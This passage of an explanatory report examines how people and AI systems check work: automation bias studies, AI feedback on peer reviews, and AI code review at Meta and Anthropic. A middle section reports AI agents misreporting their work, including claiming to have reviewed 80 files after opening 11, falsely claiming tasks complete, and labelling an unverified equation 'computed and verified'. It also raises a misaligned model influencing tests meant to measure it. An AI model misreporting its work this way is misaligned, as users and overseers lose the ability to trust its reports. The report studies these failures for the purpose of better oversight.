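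When Hawk-Eye could review their calls, tennis officials' rate of initial mistakes was 1.1 percentage points lower for balls landing within 100 mm of a line. If officials had been less careful because Hawk-Eye could correct them, the rate would have been higher. The standard error was 0.8 points, so chance could explain the improvement, but a rise of much more than half a point is unlikely. Shots other than serves are slower and give officials more time to judge. On those shots the rate was 2.3 points lower, though this estimate is also uncertain.

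The kind of mistake changed more clearly. Overturning an "in" call during a rally settles who won the point, but when Hawk-Eye overturns an "out" call, play has already stopped, and the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument. Officials seem to have become more eager to avoid wrong "out" calls. The rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, for balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, while the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points for balls landing up to 20 mm inside it.

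Officials also became less likely during a match to repeat a kind of mistake on close balls after Hawk-Eye had overturned it, especially after a wrong "out" call. Tournaments didn't adopt review at random, so this adjustment helps support the idea that review itself changed officials' behaviour. When Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments observed both with and without review, the shift was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant.

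Such a shift can affect the value of a machine check even if people make no more mistakes. Almog and colleagues calculated that, if both kinds of mistake were equally harmful and corrections had no downside, the officials' response would make review worth about 32% more than forecast under the assumption of no response. If an uncorrected wrong "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, review would be worth less than forecast.

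Scientific journals are another favourable case. Psychology papers usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that depends mainly on sample size) and a p-value, which anyone can calculate from the other two. A program called statcheck redoes the calculation and flags any mismatch. *The Effectiveness of Implementing Statcheck in the Peer Review Process to Avoid Statistical Reporting Errors* (Michèle Nuijten and Jelte Wicherts, 2023) compared two journals that adopted the program with two similar journals that did not, using more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 reported results from before and after the change. Mismatches fell considerably more steeply at the journals that used statcheck.

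If authors and reviewers did check less carefully, the effect was therefore too small to cancel the program's benefit for this kind of error. But the study used statcheck to count errors, so it could not detect other kinds of mistakes. Reviewers might have become less careful about whether a paper used the right statistical test, and the results would have looked the same.

The largest randomised trial in this group took place at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, built a system to comment on peer reviews. It used several copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5, an AI model that is now long out of date, to look for vague criticism, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers received the feedback about an hour after submitting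 a review and were free to ignore it. Only they and the conference's programme chairs could see it.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. Some reviews chosen for feedback never received any, mostly because the AI classified them as not needing it. Even if reviewers had revised none of those, the rate among all chosen reviews would have been about 22%. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews in which reviewers had used much of the feedback. Without knowing which version was which, they preferred the revised one 89% of the time.

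Feedback also led reviewers to engage slightly more later. Those in the feedback group wrote replies to the papers' authors that were 5.5% longer on average, although the AI did not comment on those replies. Length is a weak measure of care, and the trial didn't measure whether reviewers found more errors in the papers. The trial also can't show whether people write worse first drafts when they expect an AI to help afterwards, because reviewers in both groups wrote their first drafts before any feedback arrived.

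### Why the results differ

The studies differ in when the machine responded. The flight aid, the spelling checker, the recruiting algorithm and the emissions suggestions all gave people an answer before they had finished forming their own. The umpires, the conference reviewers and the authors who submitted papers to the journals had already committed themselves. People can't take their conclusions from a machine that responds only after they have made a judgement, but knowing that another check will follow can still make them less careful, as it did with the early-career nurses in the simulated medication rounds.

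Accountability may explain why the umpires behaved differently from the nurses, since everyone in the stadium sees an overturned call. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in another flight experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), and found that students made fewer errors when they expected to account for their accuracy or overall performance. The ICLR reviewers revised their reviews after private feedback, so people don't seem to need public embarrassment to improve finished work, but it may matter more for the care they take the first time.

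The effort of correcting the machine, or the trouble of being corrected by it, mainly changed how willing people were to object. Having to type in the right value made workers in Beck and colleagues' study less willing to reject a figure, whether it was right or wrong. The prospect of an argument over a replay made umpires less willing to call a close ball out. Accuracy didn't change much in either case. In signal detection terms, people's threshold for objecting shifted, while their ability to tell good from bad stayed roughly the same. An employer who makes objections easier should therefore expect more false alarms as well as more detected errors.

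Workload may also explain the tennis result. Each line judge only decides whether balls near one line are in or out, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no complacency when people had a single task. An engineer with a queue of pull requests to review and their own program to finish is more like the student handling a joystick, a map and a set of gauges at once.

The studies also measured different things. The flight experiments focused on planted cases that the aid would get wrong, while the statcheck study measured the total number of errors of the kind the program can catch. By a similar overall measure, the flight aid was a success too. A study can therefore find both that people check less and that total errors fall, as we would expect from the formula for combined detection.

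Answerability has the best experimental support of these explanations. Timing fits the pattern across studies, but none of them varied timing alone. If timing does matter, an AI code reviewer could affect the programmer who wrote a change differently from the colleague who reviews it. The programmer gets the AI's comments after finishing the work, much as an umpire gets Hawk-Eye's answer after making a call. But the comments may appear before the colleague opens the pull request, as the flight aid's announcements did for the students before they had checked for themselves.

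### Is it reasonable to check a reliable machine less?

Some researchers object to treating reduced checking as a failing. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often an ideal operator would check. An operator who divides their attention sensibly among several instruments will only occasionally check one that rarely fails. They will miss some of its failures, so counting missed failures can't distinguish them from a careless operator.

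This is a fair criticism of the 1993 experiment, in which the people who missed more failures had seen a system behave consistently and had other work to do. It also fits the overall scores in Skitka's experiment, which improved when students relied on the aid. But the students' individual decisions are harder to defend. They thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They therefore expected almost one instruction in five to be wrong, and a glance at the gauges or the map would have exposed the error, but they still followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. They also kept the symbol on its target no better than students without the aid, so there was no visible benefit from the attention they saved.

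The students had little reason to care, since they were taking part for course credit. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that weak incentives explain much of the evidence for automation bias. Nine of the studies it collected found the bias and four did not. All four gave experts tasks that suited their expertise. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, often for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies that gave experts realistic tasks also found some bias, but the evidence was much weaker.

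Incentives are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were professionals doing familiar work, and the experienced ones were the most affected. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus for accuracy, which made no meaningful difference, but this was a weak test because the bonus was 75 pence and only the most accurate tenth could win it.

Even when checking less is rational for the person doing the work, it may be bad for everyone else. Suppose an AI leaves an error in one item out of 200, and a person who spends five minutes checking each item finds 60% of these errors. Finding one error then takes about 28 hours. If an undetected error takes a company 100 hours to repair, checking saves the company far more time than it takes. But an employee who has other deadlines and will never hear about the error simply loses those 28 hours. In Dell'Acqua's theory,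 too, recruiters respond sensibly to their incentives by making less effort as the AI improves, and the joint decisions can get worse as a result.

To rely on a machine rationally, people also need to know how reliable it is and to change their behaviour as they learn more. The evidence that they do this is mixed. Recruiters with the worse algorithm learned to work with it and improved over time. Bengio and colleagues report research in which people's first experiences with a system strongly shaped how they used it later. But in the annotation experiment, workers who began with three wrong suggestions treated the next seven almost exactly as workers who began with three right ones did. Three examples are not many, but three failures in a row gave workers good reason to become more suspicious.

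It is harder to learn how reliable a machine is when it rarely makes mistakes. Someone who checks a tenth of the output of an AI that errs once in 200 items will find an error only about once in every 2,000 items produced, even if they miss nothing in the items they check. If the AI became four times less reliable, they would still find an error only about once in every 500. A person who has sensibly cut back on checking therefore has little chance of noticing when they should check more.

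## Does AI carry out the checks it is given?

The hopeful prediction about AI checkers assumes that an AI will carry out all the checks it is given. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune about a user who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to go through 80 files, flag the problems and fix what it could. The agent replied that it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11 (Nolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*). The story is second-hand, but AI developers have documented similar behaviour in their own models.

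### Skipped steps and false reports

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) reports early tests of Codex, the company's coding agent. When testers set Codex an extremely difficult or impossible task, such as changing code that didn't exist, it "would often falsely claim to have completed the task". OpenAI then trained the model with penalties for reports that didn't match its actions. The share of artificial test cases in which the agent correctly said it couldn't finish rose from 15% to 85%, which still left about one case in seven without an honest admission.

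More capable models still have this problem. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 describes a case in which the model edited a research draft to say that an equation had been "computed and verified". According to OpenAI's monitoring system, the model knew this was untrue. When someone challenged it, the model found that its script had assigned the expected answer instead of computing it. OpenAI says such behaviour is rare, but it saw serious misbehaviour more often than with the previous model. It suspects that greater persistence is part of the cause, so an agent may misreport its work in trying to finish a task as well as in trying to save effort.

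The next generation misreported its work less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of whether models misrepresent their coding work, for instance by claiming checks they never made. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, where the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out its standard instructions against it, so the results are better evidence of progress than of how often agents misreport in ordinary use.

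An AI doesn't get tired, but it does work with limited computing power. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that developers train models to solve problems without using too much computing power, which can conflict with what users ask for. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions. She concluded that the tool had started to cut its reasoning short and to choose the easiest action over the best one. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

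Customers make a similar trade when they choose a cheaper setting. The Opus 5.5 reviewer that Shen and colleagues tested caught far fewer faulty changes at low effort than at high effort. A developer's change to a model can make checks less thorough for every customer at once, even if none of them chose it, whereas a hurried engineer skips checks on only one team's code.

### What a narrow instruction leaves out

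An AI can also complete the check it was asked for and leave out a more serious problem that it could have reported. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) generated 64 written radiology cases. Each described a nodule (a small spot on the lung) and an unrelated, more urgent finding, such as air trapped under pressure around a lung. When asked to report all clinically significant findings, four models mentioned the urgent finding in almost every case. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the urgent finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

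People also fail to report things they weren't asked to look for. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a gorilla that the researchers had added to the image. The models' omissions are harder to explain as oversights, because each model could report the finding when asked an open-ended question.

The size of the gap depends on the model. In a smaller test with 24 of the cases, GPT-5 never mentioned the urgent finding when the instruction was about the nodule, though only nine of its comparisons were usable. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it at least 83% of the time, even when told to report only on the nodule. AI judges scored the answers. All these models are older than today's best.

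A similar gap would be easy to miss in code review, which Shin did not test. A company might ask an AI to look for security holes and measure how many it finds. That score would not show whether the AI reports a change that would delete customers' data. In Shin's main experiment, the models completed the requested nodule work-up in about nine cases out of ten, so they would have looked competent if scored only on that task.

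### Trusting another tool's assurances

Many review systems give the AI results from other software to read. A static analyser, for example, examines code without running it and reports where a safety check is present or missing. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether AI models notice when such a report is wrong. They took pairs of real functions (short units of a program), one with a security hole and the other with the hole repaired, and attached notes to them. Some notes falsely described a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing one as missing (a false alarm). The model could disprove either kind by reading the function.

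One DeepSeek model found 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true, but 64% when they gave false assurances about the same operations. False assurances also lowered the results of four of seven other models by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model set-ups, and sometimes improved it because the model searched for the safety check and found it. All the models came from four Chinese developers, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the AI reviewers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell.

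This resembles automation bias in people. Like the students with the flight aid, the models often didn't check for themselves. In its reviews, the DeepSeek model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

Warning the model didn't reliably help. Presenting the assurances as claims still to be verified raised detection by 18 points on the first set of functions, but the gain was smaller on new functions and could have been due to chance. Asking the model for a verdict before showing it the notes raised detection by only five points. A separate verification step worked better. The model first checked each note against the code, then reviewed the code with a list of the notes that had failed. On new functions with false assurances, this raised detection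 from 54% to 66%. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

A team that shows its AI reviewer the analyser's results may therefore have fewer independent checks than it thinks. If the analyser passes a faulty line and the AI relies on that result, the AI misses the error too. The formula for combined detection would then overstate how many errors the team catches.

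### Right once, wrong on a near copy

Repeating a check would catch random lapses, but not those that recur every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models got between 96% and 98% of tasks right. But on average, they succeeded in all four attempts at every variant in only 86% of groups.

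If each attempt had failed independently at the same rate, the models would have got all 16 attempts right for only about 60% of groups. Their errors were therefore concentrated in particular tasks. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed on all six attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer, solved 97.8% of tasks on a single try and 97.9% at least once in four tries, so rerunning it would have gained almost nothing.

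Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that earlier models had failed, gave the models no tools, and found that most of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often models err in code review. But the pattern fits Shen and colleagues' repeated code reviews, in which no verdict changed.

When one of the 12 best models failed any of the four variants in a group, it usually failed only one and solved the other three every time. An AI's catching an error once is therefore weak evidence that it will catch a slightly different version of that error.

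### Reviewing its own work

An agent that writes a program and then reviews it in the same session starts from its own earlier conclusions. Liu and Gao cite research in which models generally failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. In their own small pilot, they asked a model to reconsider its verdicts on 30 pairs of functions. It changed seven, and five of those changes were new false alarms about repaired code.

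A review is closer to an independent check when the model does it in a new session, without the earlier reasoning. The separate verification step in Liu and Gao's experiment used the same model, so a model can catch some faults it would otherwise accept when checking is a separate task. But a new session can't give the model knowledge or abilities it lacks. If the model wrote a fault because it misunderstands how a database handles dates, it will probably have the same misunderstanding when it reviews the code.

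A different model helps when it has different weaknesses. Shin had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for omissions in 24 nodule reports by GPT-4o mini, all of which had left out the urgent finding. Sonnet caught every omission and raised false alerts on only 3 of 24 similar cases with no urgent finding. However, Sonnet also had a broader instruction, and the wording probably mattered more than the change of model. GPT-4o mini could report nearly all such findings when asked an open question, and Sonnet missed about half when asked only about the nodule.

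Using another developer's model does not guarantee different blind spots either. In one of Kelly and colleagues' groups, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they rarely failed the other three.

### When a model helps test itself

AI developers face this problem when they test new models for safety. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had used the model extensively to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, one whose goals its developer did not intend, could influence the tests meant to measure it.

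Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It believed its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. That finding is weaker if it relied partly on tests the model had helped to repair, though Anthropic also had other evidence, including studies of the model's internal workings and some outside testing.

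A model can spoil a test without meaning to. If Opus 4.6 misunderstood what a test was for, it could repair the test wrongly and then misread the results because of the same mistake. A person might notice, but the time pressure that led people to ask the AI for help could also lead them to skip checking its work. Anthropic warned that with development schedules still tight, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

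*Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Peter Wildeford, who credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail but called for independent evaluators with real authority. Outside evaluators would avoid some of the shared blind spots if they didn't use the same model for their analysis.

In its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The card also cites outside testing by the research group METR as consistent with one of Anthropic's assessments.

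OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a smaller part in its own evaluation. To estimate how often the model would misbehave, the company replayed coding sessions with simulated tools and had Sol judge whether the replays looked real. Sol mistook the replay for the original 42% of the time; a rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Using Sol as the judge is easier to defend here, because the simulation had to look real to Sol in particular.

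Developers can measure how much the results depend on which model does the judging. Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models in their study, to classify the reasons for wrong answers, then had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon repeat the work. The two gave the same cause in 84% of cases. Both could still be wrong when they agree, but a person's time would be most useful on the 16% where they disagreed.

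### Evidence that a check took place

Despite these failures, machine checks have a practical advantage over human ones because a computer can record each step. Someone could find out that Claude Code had opened 11 files and easily send it back to the other 69, but nobody can look up how many lines a colleague read before approving a change.

However, the record has to come from the system the agent works in, not from the agent's own account, which includes its written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, even though Astra behaved better overall. OpenAI trained its Codex agent to link its claims to the files it had changed and the output of the commands it had run, so that a user could check the claims against them.

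Spot checks against such records quickly expose an agent that skips most of its work. Checking two of the 80 files at random would have given a 98% chance of finding at least one that Claude Code never opened. But if it had skipped only four, checking ten at random would have given a 42% chance of finding at least one of them. Software can compare the agent's whole list with the system's log and find all four.

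A model can open a file without checking it, though. In one of Liu and Gao's experiments, printing the contradicting line of code right beside a false assurance made no difference to whether the model accepted the assurance. A log would still have recorded that the model received the line.

Running the program gives stronger evidence, but how strong depends on what the test can reveal. The GPT-5.6 script that contained its own answer would have produced that answer on every run. Changing an input and checking whether the result changed would have been a better test. In Shen and colleagues' study, every faulty change had also passed the ordinary tests.

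The best evidence that an agent has done a check is a result it could get only by doing the work, such as finding a planted error. If the user had planted errors in five of the 80 files at random, an agent that opened 11 files would on average have opened fewer than one of the five. The planted errors would need to vary in form as well as location, since a model that catches one version may miss another.

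## What happened when software companies gave code review to AI?

Software companies began giving code review to AI because agents were writing code faster than people could read it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change a person added to the main body of code contained 105.9% more significant lines than a year earlier. Changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for over 80% of that rise. If both figures applied to the same changes, each developer would be producing about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

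*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the industry publisher LeadDev. In the survey, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written, and 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and stands to gain from such worries.

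Even so, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before accepting it. By their own account, then, most of these organisations used AI review in addition to human review. Only 22% said their organisations tracked the defects that reached live products, so few could tell whether more errors were getting through. Meta and Anthropic went further by letting some changes through with no human review, and both published results.

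### How Meta's system approves a change

Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), first checks whether a change is eligible, which depends mainly on where the change came from. Some changes come from programs that apply a fixed rule across the code, such as moving every call from an old interface to a new one. Engineers approve the rule once, and RADAR accepts the resulting changes without an AI review of each.

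Other changes come from RACER, an AI agent that follows prepared instructions for jobs such as removing unused code. To qualify, each set of instructions needs a 60-day record with no production incidents (failures in live services), few reverts and few rejections by people. Daily limits stop any one set from overloading the system. Engineers' own changes can also qualify, unless they touch open-source code or code covered by US financial-reporting law.

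A machine-learning model then gives each eligible change a risk score that predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident. By default, only the safest 5% of engineers' own changes can continue. The cut-off is 20% for most AI sources and 50% for RACER instructions with a good record.

Next, a language model reads the code. It checks whether each part of the change fits a safe category, such as added tests or deleted dead code, and looks for signs of risk, such as logic errors and security holes. The model accepts the change only if every part is safe and its confidence is at least eight out of ten. If it finds any sign of risk, the change goes to a human reviewer.

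The change then goes through deterministic validation, a set of fixed checks, such as automated tests, that don't depend on a model's judgement. A change from an automated source that passes everything lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. An engineer whose own change passes can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. RADAR waives that later review if the change also meets stricter criteria.

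By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed about 535,000 changes and landed about 331,000. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

### Why the low incident rate doesn't show that AI reviews better

RADAR picks changes that a model predicts will be safe, so they should cause fewer incidents no matter who reviews them. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes as risky, including 60% of those that cause incidents. At that setting, flagged changes would cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, even if every change got the same review. RADAR uses stricter cut-offs than that for most sources and applies several other filters.

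The gap is far larger for incidents (fiftyfold) than for reverts (threefold), which also suggests selection, because the risk score mainly predicts incidents. Careful AI reviewing could produce the same pattern, and Meta's data can't separate the two explanations because changes were not randomly assigned to RADAR or to people. Sending a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers would be a fairer test.

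Adams and colleagues also give the revert and incident rates for all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not land. Human reviewers presumably handled many of those. According to a footnote, experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that human review would have caught none of them, though the wording is unclear. Even if they did conclude this, they were judging in hindsight.

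Meta also relaxed one risk cut-off from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and the paper describes safety as stable afterwards. But it gives only overall revert and incident rates, without separating those from before and after the cut-off was relaxed. Other organisations can therefore learn little from it about the extra risk of loosening their own cut-offs.

The paper claims that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. Perhaps human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would make RADAR's time about 77% shorter. The paper also reports a 35% reduction in the median time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review, which is at least possible. Some of that saving may again come from selection, since simple changes tend to get through review quickly anyway.

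However, RADAR can be worthwhile even if the AI is no better than people at reviewing code. The stronger case for it is that people would have found little to catch in the selected changes. If those changes cause incidents at a fiftieth of the usual rate, having people review them all could prevent only those few incidents. Whether errors fall overall depends on how reviewers use the time they save, and the paper doesn't measure whether they now read risky changes more closely.

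### The Claude Code team's layers

Anthropic's Claude Code team has AI do most of the reading in code review, for a wider range of changes. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. Wang (2026) describes the review process in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a separate agent reviews the change in a new session.

Each pull request must then pass automated tests and two AI reviews, one general and one for security. In the general review, several agents look for bugs in parallel and others vote on each finding. Unresolved findings from either review block the change. A classifier then rates the risk and sets the number of required human approvals at zero, one or two.

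*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a blogger's assessment of the process, lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that control automated testing as parts of the code that always need a person's approval. Once a change has merged, Anthropic's staff use it first, behind a switch that can turn it off quickly. Anthropic then releases it more widely in stages, and engineers can roll back a faulty version.

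When Anthropic launched its review product in March 2026, it said that approving a pull request was "still a human call". By October, its Claude Code team was letting some changes merge without a human approver. The team wants most changes to merge with no more than one person involved, who may be the author, so a change could reach users without a second person reading it.

Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes in total. Users are affected by the total number of faults, though a product with more features might reasonably have more.

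The falling share is encouraging, but it can't be credited to AI review alone. The models writing the code may have improved, or the team may have split its work into smaller changes. Counting reverts also misses faults that engineers handle by turning off the feature or making a further change. And when the team published its figures in mid-October, the September changes had had less time to go wrong than the June ones.

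According to paddo, the team turns every past incident into a test case for its reviewer and drops any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model that doesn't raise the score. These cases are more relevant to the team's code than a public benchmark, but they include only errors that somebody eventually noticed. After one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, the team capped reviews at three rounds, after which the author has to rethink the change.

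paddo's main objection is that the bug hunters, the voters and the security reviewer are all Claude, so their votes aren't independent. The blogger checked 51 cases in which a model from another developer had reviewed a change after Claude. In 45 of them, the other model found at least one bug that held up when Claude checked it, and in 29 it found a serious one. One such bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out.

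These figures are rough because one large change produced 12 of the 29 serious cases, some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews, and no comparison group got a second review from Claude. But in the blogger's separate coding tests, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. These results also suggest that running the same model again adds less than running a different one.

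### What outside researchers found

*Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched another set of reviewing agents in November 2026. Anthropic has a commercial reason to publish favourable results, so evidence from a company that only buys such tools is useful.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests with AI. The firm supplied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests but took no part in the analysis. After ten months, the firm had almost reached its target and was attributing about 90% of pull requests to AI in its own labels.

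Each reviewer ended up with about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the order, AI reviewed more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. In the earlier formula, c fell, and h probably fell with it. Yet the rates of reverts and later fixes stayed flat.

These results fit the view that AI can make up for neglected human checking, since the rate of known failures didn't rise when people checked less. But people may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, in which case less human checking would hardly affect the rate. With about twice as many changes, a flat rate also means about twice as many reverts. Because He and colleagues didn't randomise the coding tools or the AI reviews, they can't say what would have happened without the AI reviewer.

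In open-source AI research projects on GitHub, people kept reviewing code but commented less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests with a human review held at about 80% where there was no sign of AI authorship. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. The rate was lowest, at times below 30%, for contributors the study calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many agents at once. Human comments per thousand lines also fell. An organisation that counted only completed reviews would miss much of this decline.

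AI review doesn't seem to have relieved the pressure on reviewers either. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24 others. Developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. Those who were already overloaded may have been more likely to turn to AI, which could hide some benefit, but the result doesn't support the idea that buying an AI reviewer is enough.

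### Comments and caught errors

The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this doesn't show how many errors those comments prevented. Anthropic also reports that its tool found something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues each, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50.

Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That figure may understate the errors, because an engineer who ignores a doubtful comment may never mark it. A correct comment can also be too trivial to act on. More useful figures would be the share of comments that led to a fix, the seriousness of the faults fixed, and the number of faults that still reached users.

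In two studies of open-source projects, programmers acted on a smaller share of review comments from AI than from people. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid human comments led to changes in the code, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covered 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects, up to November 2025. Programmers adopted 56.5% of the specific code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents.

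Programmers adopted about 14,600 of the 88,011 suggestions from AI agents and about 14,500 of the 25,673 from people, so AI reviewers contributed about as many adopted suggestions despite their lower adoption rate. But programmers had to read or ignore about 73,000 AI suggestions that they didn't use, compared with about 11,000 human ones. Adopted AI suggestions also tended to make the code longer and more complex. The projects already used AI reviewers heavily, and the tools have improved since.

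### Work that nobody would have done

Some of the AI's findings come from checks that people would not have made. When Anthropic's tool reviewed a change to the encryption code in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, it found an older bug in neighbouring code that was silently wiping stored encryption keys. A human reviewer reads the change and has little reason to look through the code around it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a reviewer that put most of its effort into existing code.

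Discoveries like the TrueNAS bug fit the hopeful prediction well, because there was no human check for the AI to displace. But a review costs $15 to $25 on average, according to Anthropic, and each old bug it finds is more work for an engineer. A team could also spend its time repairing old faults that rarely cause trouble while new changes wait.

AI-written changes can also be work that people would not otherwise have done. At the time of Meta's study, RACER was landing about 3,000 changes a week, many of them the kind of upkeep that busy teams put off. If people would have left a piece of dead code in place, landing its removal without human review takes away no check they used to make, but it does create a new opportunity for error. The AI-reviewed change should then be compared with no change at all, so a low revert rate matters less than whether the upkeep was worth the faults it introduced.

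### What an AI review does to a person's search

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how an AI's comments affect the person who reads them, which is hard to learn from company records. The study involved 29 developers with professional experience. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 short programs, including logic errors, duplicated code and misleading documentation. They analysed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions.

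In one condition, developers worked without AI. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. In a third, they started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written that review themselves but told participants it was AI-generated, to imitate a much better future tool.

Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review found no more of the planted problems than those working alone. The median was 50% in both groups, although ChatGPT had already listed 42% of the problems on average. If the reviewers with ChatGPT's list had searched as well as those working alone, and their misses had been independent of ChatGPT's, together they would have found about 71%.

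The shortfall may have arisen without any loss of effort, because people were good at finding the same problems as ChatGPT, but those who started from its review also looked in fewer places. Across all the reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, mostly near the places ChatGPT had already pointed out, while people working alone commented on 484. This resembles the flight experiments, in which students with an aid often missed what it did not announce.

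The AI did lead people to report more problems of other kinds. Reviews that started from one by ChatGPT averaged 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 for reviews without AI. Two experienced developers rated the extra issues from ChatGPT as less serious than the planted ones. Such reviews might score as an improvement on Anthropic's measure, the share of changes with substantive comments, even though reviewers caught no more of the serious problems.

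AI didn't save time either. Reviews took an average of 42 minutes without AI, 56 with ChatGPT's comments and 57 with the complete list, though the differences could be due to chance. People seem to have spent some of that time checking the comments. Those given the complete list kept nearly all of it. Reviewers in all three conditions were about equally confident in their work.

With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment was too small to rule out a benefit or a harm. The regression results are consistent with ChatGPT's review either halving or doubling the odds that a reviewer found a given problem. The programs were at most 528 lines long, and GPT-4 is far behind today's models. If a newer AI listed 90% of the serious problems, a reviewer who accepted the list and added nothing would do much better than one working alone. Searching less widely would matter mostly for the kinds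 of error the AI can't find.

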